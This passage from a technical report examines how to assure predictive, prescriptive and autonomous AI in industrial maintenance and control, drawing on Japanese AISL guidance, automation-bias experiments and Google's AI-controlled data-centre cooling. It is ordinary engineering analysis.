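The Liaison Council leaves the plant owner and the vendor to agree on such numbers, after a trial if necessary. This is sensible because pipes and their contents differ, but it means a company can follow the whole procedure and still choose a limit that is too generous.

The Council does specify how strict the process must be, by assigning the safety requirement a level called AISL, which can be 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1. AISL 1 corresponds to SIL 1, and the lower levels to no SIL. The Council prohibits assigning a safety function of SIL 2 or higher to a machine-learning component. The level depends on the worst harm a wrong output could cause and on how well people can catch the error. Because the thickness model only supplies information for an engineer's decision, it qualifies for the most lenient category. A model in this category needs AISL 0.1 if the worst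 outcome is a very minor injury, and 0.2 for more serious injuries. If someone could die, the company must carry out a full SIL assessment.

A higher AISL brings stricter requirements for data and development. For pipe thickness, the Council suggests limiting the model to a specific type of corrosion. Developers should consider climate and salt from the sea, and check that they have enough data for each range of contents, flow rate, material and pressure. After introducing the model, the company should compare the forecasts with the actual condition of replaced pipes.

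The lenient category is questionable if engineers stop measuring pipes that are forecast to be healthy. In the Council's image-screening example, a model uses photographs to select pipes for visual inspection. An engineer reviews the selected pipes, but nobody checks the rest. The Council therefore treats "no inspection needed" as a final decision and puts the model in the strictest category, where even a minor injury normally calls for a full SIL assessment. The same reasoning supports a stricter category for thickness forecasts if engineers routinely skip measurements because of them.

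The Liaison Council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) describes a Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC system that grades corrosion in photographs as A (response required), B (follow-up required) or C (no problem). Engineers check the images graded A or B, while inspection patrols continue in parallel and can find corrosion that the model has graded C. If the patrols stopped and nobody checked the C images, a single wrong grade could leave a corroded pipe in service.

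Japan's High Pressure Gas Safety Act and its regulations also require companies to measure wall thickness once a year. Many plant owners voluntarily measure more often, up to once a month for risky pipes. A forecast can therefore replace only the extra measurements, and on pipes the law covers, the required measurement should reveal a forecast error within a year.

A good forecast can also make a plant safer, because corrosion sometimes speeds up between inspections and a model that runs continuously may detect the change months before the next measurement. As with the compressor, the safest rule is that a forecast may bring a measurement forward but never postpone one. Few business cases are limited to this use, probably because it saves less money than postponing measurements as well.

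### Testing on other machines and later dates

Before relying on a model's forecasts, a company needs to test it under conditions that resemble future use. Developers usually train a model on some of their data and test it on the rest, but the result depends heavily on how they divide the data. Readings from the same machine share features such as its usual vibration and its sensor's quirks. If that machine's readings appear in both the training and test data, the model can do well by recognising the machine and may do much worse on a new one.

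*Seamless Deployment of Machine Learning Inference at the Far Edge* (2026) describes a model trained and tested on 48,755 samples from 200 simulated aircraft engines. The model detected 91% of approaching failures in a test set containing 20% of the samples. The split was stratified, so the training and test sets had the same proportion of failures, but stratifying doesn't by itself keep each engine's samples in one set. If the split was otherwise random, an average engine would have contributed about 195 samples to training and 49 to testing. To support a claim about new engines, a 20% test set would have to consist of 40 whole engines excluded from training.

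Developers should also divide the data by time, training on earlier readings and testing on later ones. A random division lets the model learn from readings taken after the one it has to predict, which it can't do in service. It also hides the effects of ageing equipment and changing materials. A strict test uses only later readings from machines the model has never seen.

This leaves little data for some applications. For one pipe model, Yokogawa used thickness measurements from 20 locations over two years. A test by location would have only 20 independent cases to split between training and testing, even if there were 500 readings. The system also uses two models in sequence. The first estimates current thickness from process data, and the second uses that estimate to forecast thickness 30 days ahead. Errors in the estimate can therefore affect the forecast, so the test should compare the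 final forecast with a measurement made 30 days later.

### Calibration and prediction intervals

Maintenance staff also need to know how far to trust an individual forecast. If a well *calibrated* model gives machines a 20% chance of failing within a month, about 20 in every 100 of them will fail in that time. Without calibration, the cost comparison above is unreliable, because a stated risk of 2% might really be 10%. Checking calibration takes many cases. Among 200 machines with a stated risk of 2%, a company should expect four failures but could easily see seven by chance.

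A *prediction interval* is a range that should contain the true value of a quantity such as wall thickness. Split conformal prediction can calculate this range from the model's past errors, and it works with any kind of model. The following version gives only a lower limit, because the danger is that the wall is too thin.

1. Train the model on one group of pipes.
2. Use it to forecast the thickness of 19 other pipes, then measure them. Subtract each measurement from its forecast, so that an overestimate gives a positive error.
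3. Sort the 19 errors from lowest to highest and take the 18th. Suppose it is 0.4 mm.
4. Subtract 0.4 mm from every new forecast. A forecast of 5.3 mm gives a lower limit of 4.9 mm.

If the pipe needs replacing at 5.0 mm, an engineer should measure it, even though the forecast alone looked safe. The method's lower limit should be correct at least 90% of the time, because the new pipe's error is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places when ranked with the other 19, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18. A 99% guarantee would require at least 99 pipes in the second group.

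*Scalable, Technology-Agnostic Diagnosis and Predictive Maintenance for Point Machine using Deep Learning* (Ci, Di Santi and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that classifies faults in the machines that switch trains between tracks. The model uses the machine's power signal, and conformal prediction shows maintainers how certain each result is.

The guarantee requires new cases to be *exchangeable* with the earlier ones, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change the statistics. Wear breaks this assumption because it only goes one way. Next year's pipes will be older and thinner than those in the calibration group, and corrosion may have accelerated. If the model underestimates corrosion by 0.1 mm a year, its thickness forecasts will be 0.4 mm too high after four years, which uses up the entire margin. Although the display will still show 90% reliability, the lower limit will be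 correct for only about half the pipes if the model's original errors were evenly spread around zero.

The 90% is also an average across all pipes. The limit could hold for 98% of straight sections but only 60% of bends, where fast-moving fluid can wear the wall more quickly. Engineers can reduce both problems by calculating separate margins for different types of pipe and updating them with recent measurements, but this requires a steady supply of new data.

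### Drift monitoring and sample inspections

*Model drift* is a model's loss of accuracy as equipment, materials or operating conditions become different from those in the training data. For a predictive maintenance system, CISA suggests logging inputs and outputs and using statistical process control to find unusual values in the predicted downtime. This would catch a sudden jump, such as one caused by a broken sensor, but could miss a forecast that slowly becomes too optimistic, since every value would still look normal. Detecting this slow change requires comparing forecasts with real measurements.

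The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) is a simple tool for this. After each measurement, the engineer calculates a new average from 20% of the latest error and 80% of the previous average, so old errors gradually lose their influence. If the pipe model's errors normally average zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 mm, the usual alarm limit for the EWMA is also 0.2 mm. If the model starts overestimating by 0.3 mm, the average rises to 0.06 mm after one measurement, 0.11 mm after two, and just over 0.2 mm after five, apart from random variation.

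A plant that measures a single location once a year needs five years to collect five measurements. If it measures 20 similar locations a year and spreads the work evenly, it collects five in three months. Cancelling measurements therefore makes the plant more dependent on the model and delays the discovery that the model no longer works.

CISA recommends setting thresholds for returning to a non-AI system when performance falls too low. For a pipe forecast, that means going back to the full measurement schedule, so the company has to keep the trained staff and equipment to do it.

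A company that reduces its inspections should still inspect a random sample of its equipment. If engineers measure only the pipes with bad forecasts, they will never find the thin pipes that had good forecasts. Random samples work well for wall thickness, because every measurement shows how far off the model was, but they work less well for rare machine failures. In the earlier example, about 940 of the 1,000 checks gave no alarm, and one of those was a miss. An inspector who chose 50 of those 940 at random would have about a 5% chance of finding it. The company should therefore also inspect the machines whose failure would do the most harm, whatever the forecast.

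### Field results and the shortage of failures

*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes a failure-prediction model that engineers ran for one month on a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs, the processors used for most AI computing. The model used temperatures, power draw and error counts. Its developers set the alarm threshold to maximize the share of alarms that were correct while still detecting a minimum share of failures. Engineers investigated alarms and sent a GPU for repair or replacement only after confirming the fault. Once the system had stabilized, it raised 50 alarms, and engineers confirmed 40 of them.

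An 80% success rate is far better than the 15% in the worked example, and there were few enough alarms for staff to investigate each one. But confirmed alarms alone don't show the miss rate, because the same 40 could have come from 45 failing GPUs or from 400.

*Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) gives a better idea of how often prediction software misses faults. Its dataset covers 93 substations, which transfer heat from a district network to buildings, with faults identified from service reports. On this past data, the software recognised normal behaviour with 98% accuracy and detected 60% of faults before the customer reported a problem. The average warning was 3.9 days, far short of the 30 days that CISA's fictional company wanted. The result supports using the software to send a technician sooner, but not to cancel routine visits, because customers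 would have noticed two in five faults first.

Some claims of success depend on very few events. *Attention-enhanced spatiotemporal deep learning for predictive maintenance in oil and gas assets* describes a model that flagged a bearing and a seal on a compressor. Staff found the seal worn and replaced it during planned maintenance four weeks after the warning. The researchers estimated savings of $360,000 for the bearing and $90,000 for the seal by assuming how much downtime the company had avoided and valuing it at $3,000 an hour. Both warnings may well have been valuable, but nobody knows whether either part would have failed before the planned shutdown, and two detections provide almost no information about the miss rate.

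Failure data are scarce partly because companies replace parts before they break, and a model that prompts earlier replacement leaves even fewer failures to record. Technicians can recover some of the missing information by examining the parts they remove. Existing records are often poor. *Exploratory Semantic Reliability Analysis of Wind Turbine Maintenance Logs* (2025) found that staff had often copied the job description word for word into the field meant for observations, leaving no separate account of what they had found.

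Developers who lack fault data for a machine can use data from similar machines. As a step towards this, *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) used EWMA charts to find the start of a fault in vibration data from one bearing. Two of the three sensor channels signalled the fault within 3.25 seconds and gave no false alarms, but the third gave three false alarms. People still had to verify the flagged data, though this took much less work than labelling the whole recording. NITE (2022), a Japanese technical evaluation body, proposed asking applicants how they had prepared substitutes for rare events missing from their training data. Assessors should ask this too, because simulated faults and faults from other machines may not resemble real faults on the machine being assessed.

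When failures are few, even good data give only a rough estimate of how many a model will detect. If a model detects 9 of 10 failures, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. The model would have to detect 29 failures in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 1 in 10. That would take about 145 generator-years of records if each generator fails once every five years on average. A company without that evidence can still use the model's forecasts to schedule extra inspections, but it has little basis for cancelling planned ones.

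## Experiments on operators who receive a diagnosis, a recommendation or automatic action

Operators usually have days to check a forecast, but they may have only minutes to accept or reject a recommendation from prescriptive AI. The main safeguard against bad advice is that the operator notices it, and operators often fail to. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to rely on an automated aid without checking it. This can lead an operator to act on a wrong output, such as advice to slow a healthy compressor (a *commission error*), or to overlook a real problem because the aid raised no alarm (an *omission error*).

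Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) measured how often people in a simulated control room follow an automated aid's wrong advice, and whether this depends on how much of the work the aid does (*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*).

### A simulated life-support system

In the first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised the air supply of a simulated space capsule. The system ran by itself until a fault, such as a leaking valve or a broken sensor, set off an alarm. The student then had to find the cause and order the right repair. The repair took 60 seconds, during which the affected subsystem needed manual control. Students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared, about twice a minute.

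The researchers divided the students at random into four groups of 14. One group worked without help, and each of the others had a different aid:

- The *diagnosis* aid named the cause of the fault.
- The *recommendation* aid also listed the actions to take.
- The *automatic execution* aid also carried out those actions once the student confirmed them.

Even the automatic execution aid needed confirmation before it acted, so it counts as prescriptive AI. The experiment compared one predictive aid with two prescriptive ones and didn't cover automation that acts without approval.

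All the students trained for a day and passed a test on the system. The researchers told those with an aid that it was very reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check every diagnosis before ordering a repair. To check a diagnosis, students clicked on readings such as a tank level or a flow rate, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. They needed two to four readings for most diagnoses, and for the hardest they also had to make small changes to the system to see how it responded.

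The experiment had five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. Everyone worked manually in the first and last blocks. In the three blocks between, the aids diagnosed all 18 faults correctly. Then the researchers added one more fault, for which the aids gave the wrong cause.

### What happened when the aid was wrong

When the aids were right, students who had one chose the correct repair first almost every time, compared with 91% of the time for students without one. Automatic execution gave the fastest results.

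| Aid | Average time to identify a fault | Average time with oxygen out of range | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 28.3 s | 143 s | 6 of 14 |
| Recommendation | 28.5 s | 138 s | 7 of 14 |
| Automatic execution | 20.9 s | 103 s | 5 of 14 |

Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the fault correctly, so it wasn't especially hard.

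The differences between the three aids were not statistically significant, but the groups were so small that this is only weak evidence that the aids are equally risky. The 95% confidence interval for 7 out of 14 runs from 23% to 77%, and for 5 out of 14 from 13% to 65%. The experiment still shows that a diagnosis alone can mislead people too, so a company can't avoid automation bias just by removing the recommendation.

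Only 7 of the 18 students who missed the aid's mistake had stopped checking. The other 11 opened every reading they needed, and the readings clearly contradicted the aid. Students who caught the mistake spent longer than usual on each reading once the readings disagreed with the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer than when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked at the numbers without taking them in.

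The researchers tested this in a second experiment with 88 students, all using the automatic execution aid. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the critical wrong diagnosis, they stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis, six of them without checking everything. Of the five who had checked everything, four couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three of these remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway and couldn't give a clear reason.

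These results weaken a common piece of evidence for human approval, a log showing that the operator opened the right screens. They also cast doubt on the planning assumption that an operator misses 1 dangerous output in 10. At a miss rate of 43% instead of 10%, the accident rate for the compressor with operator approval would be about four times as high.

The students in the laboratory were not experienced compressor operators, and they had never seen the aid fail during the experiment. But their lack of experience with failures may be realistic. If a model gives dangerous advice once in ten years, almost every such error will be the first that the operator on duty has seen. Improving the model makes errors rarer, so operators get less practice in catching them.

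### Loss of manual skill

When the students in the first experiment went back to manual control, those who had used the diagnosis or recommendation aids kept the oxygen in range better than in the first block, presumably because of practice. Those who had used automatic execution did slightly worse than before. No group got worse at diagnosing faults. The students seem to have lost, or failed to develop, only the skill that the aid had taken over.

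The effect was small, but the students had used the aids for only about two hours. Manzey and colleagues caution that such effects normally develop over months or years, so the experiment may underestimate them. Approving automatic actions does not prepare operators well to carry them out themselves, so a company whose fallback is manual operation should have operators run the process manually at regular intervals and measure how well they do it.

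### Practice with an aid that fails

In the second experiment, half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The other half received no wrong diagnosis until the critical one at the end. Within each half, some students saw 5 correct diagnoses before the critical one and others saw 20.

| Correct diagnoses before the critical error | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
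|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 followed it | 0 of 22 followed it |
| 20 | 3 of 22 followed it | 2 of 22 followed it |

One early failure reduced the share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis from about 20% to 5%. The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. Students who had seen an early failure opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others, and didn't take measurably longer.

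Participants' trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly as the aid went on working, but they kept checking just as thoroughly. Trust ratings are therefore a poor substitute for watching what people do. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, studied how automating a control-room procedure affects workload and trust. An assessor also needs to know how many wrong steps operators accept.

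Practice with one kind of failure doesn't necessarily prepare people for another. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used a similar simulation with 24 students, one of whom they later excluded. They warned everyone that the aid might fail, but only half of the students saw it fail in training, when it raised no alarm for two of ten faults. The first time the aid missed a fault in the main session, 80% of the students who had only been warned overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those with practice. The gap had almost disappeared by the second missed alarm, because both groups had then seen the aid fail.

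The last fault came with a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. All of them had recently seen the aid miss alarms, but this didn't make them suspicious enough of its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues also summarise an earlier training experiment that found the reverse. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't watch the system any more closely when the aid reported no fault.

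Compressor operators would therefore need to practise separately with missed alarms, wrong diagnoses and bad speed recommendations. None of these experiments tested a correct diagnosis followed by a bad recommendation, which a prescriptive system can also produce. For example, the system might correctly diagnose a worn bearing but recommend a speed that would cause surge. An operator who confirms the diagnosis might then accept the speed without checking it.

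In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, occurs in teams, and can't be prevented by training or instructions. Warnings alone did little in either simulation, which is consistent with their conclusion about instructions. Practice with failures clearly helped, but 2 of the 44 students who had it still followed the wrong diagnosis. The experiments lasted hours, so they can't show whether the benefit lasts through a year of correct advice. Until someone measures that, refresher sessions with new failures are a sensible precaution.

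### Does a recommendation carry more risk than a diagnosis?

Some earlier experiments found that wrong information from an aid does more harm when it comes with a recommendation. Manzey and colleagues describe one in which pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tailplane. One aid identified the type of icing, and another also recommended a response. Compared with no aid, both led to more correct decisions when they were right and fewer when they were wrong. Pilots given wrong information did worse when the aid also recommended a response, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that something didn't fit.

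Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a broader claim about the degree of automation (DOA) in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). The claim comes from their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Higher degrees improved performance when the automation worked but worsened it when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

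The meta-analysis used Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for the same order.

| Outcome as automation increases | Average tau |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | −0.34 |
| Workload as rated by the operator | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what the system is doing | −0.29 |

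These values measure how consistently an outcome rises or falls with automation. They don't measure the size of the change in seconds or errors, so an engineer can't use them in a risk calculation.

The researchers also reported that the harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action, which is roughly the step from predictive to prescriptive AI. For the six experiments that covered this step, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. Only two of the six measured manual performance after a breakdown. One was the life-support experiment with 56 students, and the other was by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*. In the life-support experiment, manual performance suffered only when the aid carried out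 the actions, and students who received recommendations did as well as those who received diagnoses. The evidence that risk increases sharply at this step is therefore weak.

An operator also knows when an aid has stopped working, but may not notice bad advice, because a wrong recommendation looks the same as a right one.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect on licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. The crews ran test procedures with different degrees of computer support. Their awareness of the plant improved with more automation, the opposite of the meta-analysis's prediction, and the expected effects on workload and performance during failures didn't appear.

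Wickens and colleagues replied that the support system never failed. A plant valve didn't close, and a working aid could well help a crew deal with that. They also objected that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, but not whether they knew the current values. The study didn't measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it could have missed a real effect. The operators' ratings did suggest that they felt less involved as automation increased.

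The first objection is persuasive, because a crew that never receives wrong advice can't show whether it would reject it. The nuclear experiment is therefore reassuring about aids that work, but it doesn't test whether operator approval is a safeguard when they fail. However, Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they consider the question open. Neither side provides a miss rate that a company can apply to its own control room.

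### Advice can help even when some errors pass

People also make mistakes without an aid, so counting only the aid's errors that they accept understates its benefit. In the life-support experiment, students with an aid faced 19 faults, and the aid misdiagnosed the last one. They made about 0.4 wrong repairs each on average, almost all on that last fault. Without an aid, they would have made about 1.7 at the unaided group's 91% success rate. The aid therefore prevented roughly three-quarters of the wrong repairs, even though 43% of students followed it when it was wrong.

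At the same acceptance rate, the aid would have to misdiagnose about one fault in five before it led to as many wrong repairs as operators make without it. This assumes that anyone who rejects a wrong diagnosis finds the right one, and that people don't become more careful as errors accumulate.

Other experiments also show benefits. In *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023), people detecting conflicts between aircraft were more accurate with an aid than without one when its advice was correct, but made more errors when it was wrong. In *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, an aid modestly improved performance on all events where it worked properly.

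But the errors that remain may be worse than the ones the aid prevents. Suppose an ordinary wrong repair costs $1,000, while following the aid's rare wrong advice costs $10,000 because the model tends to fail in unusual and dangerous conditions. Over the 19 faults, errors cost about $1,700 without the aid and about $4,300 with it, even though there are fewer of them with the aid. A model used at 20 stations can also give the same bad advice at every station on the same day, whereas 20 operators working alone would probably make different mistakes.

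Requiring human approval can make decisions less accurate than leaving them to the AI. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure*, people working with an aid mostly performed worse than the aid would have alone, which happens when people reject more good advice than bad. This suggests that removing the operator would improve average accuracy, but an operator who rejects some good advice may still be worth keeping if they catch the few errors that could wreck the machine.

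The same research found that an aid reduced the harm from time pressure only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. To apply this, operators could enter their own diagnosis before the interface shows the AI's. The extra step would be reasonable for a decision that can wait ten minutes, but there may be no time for it when a compressor is approaching surge.

### Whether explanations help

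Vendors often offer explanations to make approval more reliable. A related idea in human factors research is *automation transparency*, in which the display shows what the automation is responsible for, what it is doing and what effect it has. Designers hope this will help operators understand the system and rely on it appropriately. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) covers three studies of the idea with licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator. The first two applied it to plant automation such as interlocks and controllers.

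A display can show which rule rule-based automation is following, but a learned model may have no comparable rule, and its explanation can be wrong in the same way as its advice. If a loose sensor gives the compressor's model a false vibration reading, the explanation "high vibration at the bearing" accurately describes the basis for the recommendation but makes the bad recommendation more convincing. A more useful display would also show evidence against the recommendation, such as a normal bearing temperature from a separate sensor.

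Even that may not be enough, because many students in the life-support experiments opened contradictory readings and failed to register them. A company can test whether an explanation helps operators catch errors by giving them the same wrong recommendations with and without it. If the company tests only correct recommendations, an explanation that makes operators accept everything faster will look like an improvement.

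### Testing the operator and the AI together

For prescriptive AI, the assurance case must include a test of the operator and the model as one system. Neither the model's accuracy nor an operator's training certificate can show by itself how many wrong recommendations reach the machine. The test should run in a simulator and include deliberately wrong recommendations, mixed with enough correct ones to resemble normal use.

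Each wrong recommendation should be one that the model could plausibly make. For the compressor, the test might include:

- a loose vibration sensor that makes a healthy bearing look worn
- a real bearing fault with a proposed speed that would cause surge
- a real fault that the model doesn't report

A comparison group should handle the same events without the AI. Otherwise, an assessor can't tell whether the advice misled people or the problem was too hard for anyone. In the life-support experiment, the comparison group showed that the critical fault was easy enough to diagnose without the AI.

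Workload and time limits should also be realistic. If operators normally answer phones and acknowledge other alarms while the AI is making recommendations, they should do so in the test. They should have only as much time as the real machine would allow, so if surge would begin 90 seconds after the fault, rejecting a wrong recommendation after two minutes counts as a failure. A plant with night shifts should test some operators at night.

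Participants, like any operator counted as a protection layer, need readings that the AI doesn't use. The experiment should test whether they can get those readings in time.

The participants should ideally be the people who will use the system, but a small plant may not have enough of them. As with failure forecasts, confirming a miss rate below 1 in 10 takes 29 successes in a row, and here each must come from a different operator. Testing three operators on ten errors each wouldn't work, because after the first error they would be watching for more.

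The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faces a similar shortage in its research on human reliability. It combines experiments on licensed operators with their training records and studies of novices, and a newer programme adds formerly licensed operators and other nuclear specialists. A company could pool results from several sites or recruit former operators. If it still has too little data, it should assume a high miss rate and rely on an independent speed limit or shutdown.

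The test should record whether operators accept each recommendation, how long they take, which readings they open and what they remember of them. It should also count the good recommendations they reject, since rejecting one can be dangerous when the fault is real.

Once the system is in service, the company should keep a similar record of approvals and overrides. A low override rate can mean that the advice is good or that nobody is checking it. Suppose operators reject 30 of 1,000 recommendations, and engineers later find that 10 of the 30 were wrong. The engineers still don't know how many wrong recommendations the operators accepted. If they also review a random 200 of the 970 accepted recommendations and find 2 that were wrong, the operators probably accepted around 10 wrong ones in total, which means they are catching only about half of the bad advice.

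## Google's cooling system, from recommendations to direct control

Google's data centre cooling is an unusually well-documented case of one application moving through all three roles. Almost all the electricity that servers use turns into heat. Pumps carry the heat away in water, and cooling towers release it outdoors. Refrigeration machines called chillers help when the weather is too warm for the towers alone. In 2014, Google published a model that predicted how efficiently a data centre ran. In 2016, a newer system was recommending settings to the operators, and in 2018 Google announced that its AI was controlling the cooling directly.

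### Predicting efficiency

Data-centre engineers measure efficiency with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a site uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Google's average PUE in 2013 was 1.12, so for every kilowatt-hour its computing equipment used, cooling and other overheads used another 0.12.

*Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization* (Gao) describes a neural network trained to predict PUE from 19 inputs, including server load, outdoor temperature and the number of chillers running. The data were 184,435 readings at five-minute intervals, and the average error was 0.004. *Better data centers through machine learning* (Kava, 2014) described this as 99.6% accuracy, which is correct for a PUE of about 1.1 but makes the model look better than it is. PUE can't fall below 1, so at 1.1 the overhead is only 0.1, and an error of 0.004 is 4% of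 that. Gao also split the readings into training and test sets at random rather than by date, which makes the test easier than predicting next month's efficiency.

Staff used the predictions to find metering errors and choose cooling settings. Actual PUE was 0.02 to 0.1 higher than predicted whenever the site burned gas, which led them to discover that some gas meters were reporting in the wrong units. When electrical work forced them to reroute about 40% of a site's server traffic for several days, they used simulations and their expertise to choose new cooling settings, which reduced PUE by about 0.02. The model also predicted that warming the cooling water by 3°F would lower PUE by 0.005. Three weeks of operation confirmed this when only the cooling towers were running, but showed no such gain when the chillers were also on.

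In all these cases a person decided what to do, so the model was predictive. A wrong prediction might have wasted some electricity or an afternoon's work. Gao warned that the model could be less accurate in conditions with little data, and left analysts and operators to judge its predictions.

### Recommending settings

The 2016 system came from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe an ensemble, or group, of neural networks that predicted future PUE. Two more ensembles predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that a recommendation wouldn't push the site beyond its operating limits. Operators then vetted the recommended actions and carried them out.

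The researchers tested the system at a live data centre by turning the recommendations on and off. With them on, the site used 40% less energy for cooling, and its total overhead fell by 15%. At a PUE of 1.12, a 15% cut in overhead would lower PUE to about 1.10 and save 1.6% of the site's electricity. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports the result as a 15% improvement in overall PUE, which would lower 1.12 to 0.95, below the minimum possible value of 1. It also attributes the 40% saving to Google's global fleet, whereas Evans and Gao reported a test at one site.

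Operators learned some new practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. This saves energy because a fan's power rises with roughly the cube of its speed. Two fans at half speed move about as much air as one at full speed but use a quarter of the power.

### Why Google removed the approval step

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators said the recommendations took too much effort and supervision to carry out. They asked whether they could get similar savings without doing it by hand. Google responded by building a system in which AI in the cloud receives readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, chooses new settings and sends them to the data centre. The local control system checks the settings and applies them.

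At one decision every five minutes, the system makes 288 a day. If operators had to approve each one, they would probably stop checking most of them, as some students did in the simulated control room after far fewer correct diagnoses. The old approval step might therefore have provided little protection. Operators also have trouble judging actions they wouldn't have chosen themselves. In winter, for example, the AI produced colder water than usual, which surprised an experienced operator but saved energy. Someone approving each action might well have rejected it, and someone supervising the system can't easily tell whether an unexpected action is an improvement or a mistake.

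Google replaced approval with checks by other software and a conventional fallback. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Rule out actions in which the AI has low confidence |
| Two-layer verification | Check actions against the operators' limits in the cloud, then against separate limits in the local control system |
| Constant communication | Keep the cloud AI in contact with the cooling plant |
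| Continuous monitoring | Detect violations of the safety limits |
| Automatic failover | Go to a neutral state after a violation |
| Smooth transfer | Avoid sudden changes during a failover |
| Rules and heuristics | Run the cooling when the AI is off |
| Human override | Let an operator overrule the AI at any time |

An assessor shouldn't count these as eight protection layers, because monitoring, failover, smooth transfer and the conventional rules are parts of one fallback. If the monitoring misses a violation, the other three won't start automatically.

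The local check is probably the most valuable, because it still works when the cloud AI makes a mistake. It is much like a runtime monitor, although Gamble and Gao don't say whether it has its own sensors. Failover is weaker, because it starts only after a violation and depends on the building heating up slowly. Newer sites may heat up too quickly for that. Phaidra (2026), which sells a reinforcement-learning agent for cooling, says that servers running AI workloads can jump from idle to full power within seconds.

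Google also restricted the AI to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings in exchange for safety and reliability. It planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Even with this restriction, the improvement over past performance grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later.

The 30% figure is the reduction in electricity used per ton of cooling, where a ton is about 3.5 kW of heat removed, compared with performance before AI control. It therefore doesn't show that direct control saved less than the 40% from the 2016 recommendations. If a plant had used 0.60 kW per ton, a 12% improvement would bring it to 0.53 and a 30% improvement to 0.42. Dividing by the cooling delivered partly corrects for changes in server load but not for the weather or equipment repairs, and Gamble and Gao don't describe any other adjustment.

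### How a similar controller chooses an action

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar controller in much more technical detail. DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane tested the controller on two cooling plants. One served several buildings on a university campus, and the other a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

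The controller, called BCOOLER, sends *setpoints*, which are target values that conventional controllers try to reach. Luo and colleagues call these recommendations. However, once an operator has switched on AI control, the building accepts them without anyone approving each one, which makes BCOOLER autonomous AI. It repeats the following steps every five minutes:

1. It reads 50 measurements, such as temperatures, water flow and which machines are on.
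2. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, including chiller temperatures, pump flow and the number of cooling towers. All of them satisfy the limits on the settings.
3. Ten neural networks predict how much energy each combination will use over the next 15 minutes, along with the sensor readings needed to check 24 further limits.
4. It discards combinations that might break any of these 24 limits.
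5. It usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty.
6. It sends the settings to the building management system, which runs its own safety checks and can change them.

If step 4 leaves no combinations, the building's conventional controller takes over, following programmed rules called the sequence of operations.

The developers wrote rules for choosing the number of chillers and let the networks handle the other settings. To avoid wear, a chiller shouldn't switch on and off more than once every two hours, so before turning one off, a controller has to predict whether the remaining chillers can cope for that long. The networks' predictions covered only the next 15 minutes.

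### Filtering by uncertainty

BCOOLER's ten networks have the same design, but they start with different random parameters and receive the training data in a different order. If the data support a clear prediction, the networks tend to agree. In unfamiliar conditions their predictions usually spread out, and the standard deviation measures this spread. For an upper limit, the controller keeps an action only if:

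predicted value + α × standard deviation ≤ limit

Luo and colleagues set α to 1. Suppose the water supplied to the building must stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C), and three candidate actions have these predictions:

| Action | Highest temperature predicted | Standard deviation | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.2°F | 0.3°F | 44.5°F | Keep |
| B | 44.7°F | 0.6°F | 45.3°F | Discard |
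| C | 43.8°F | 1.5°F | 45.3°F | Discard |

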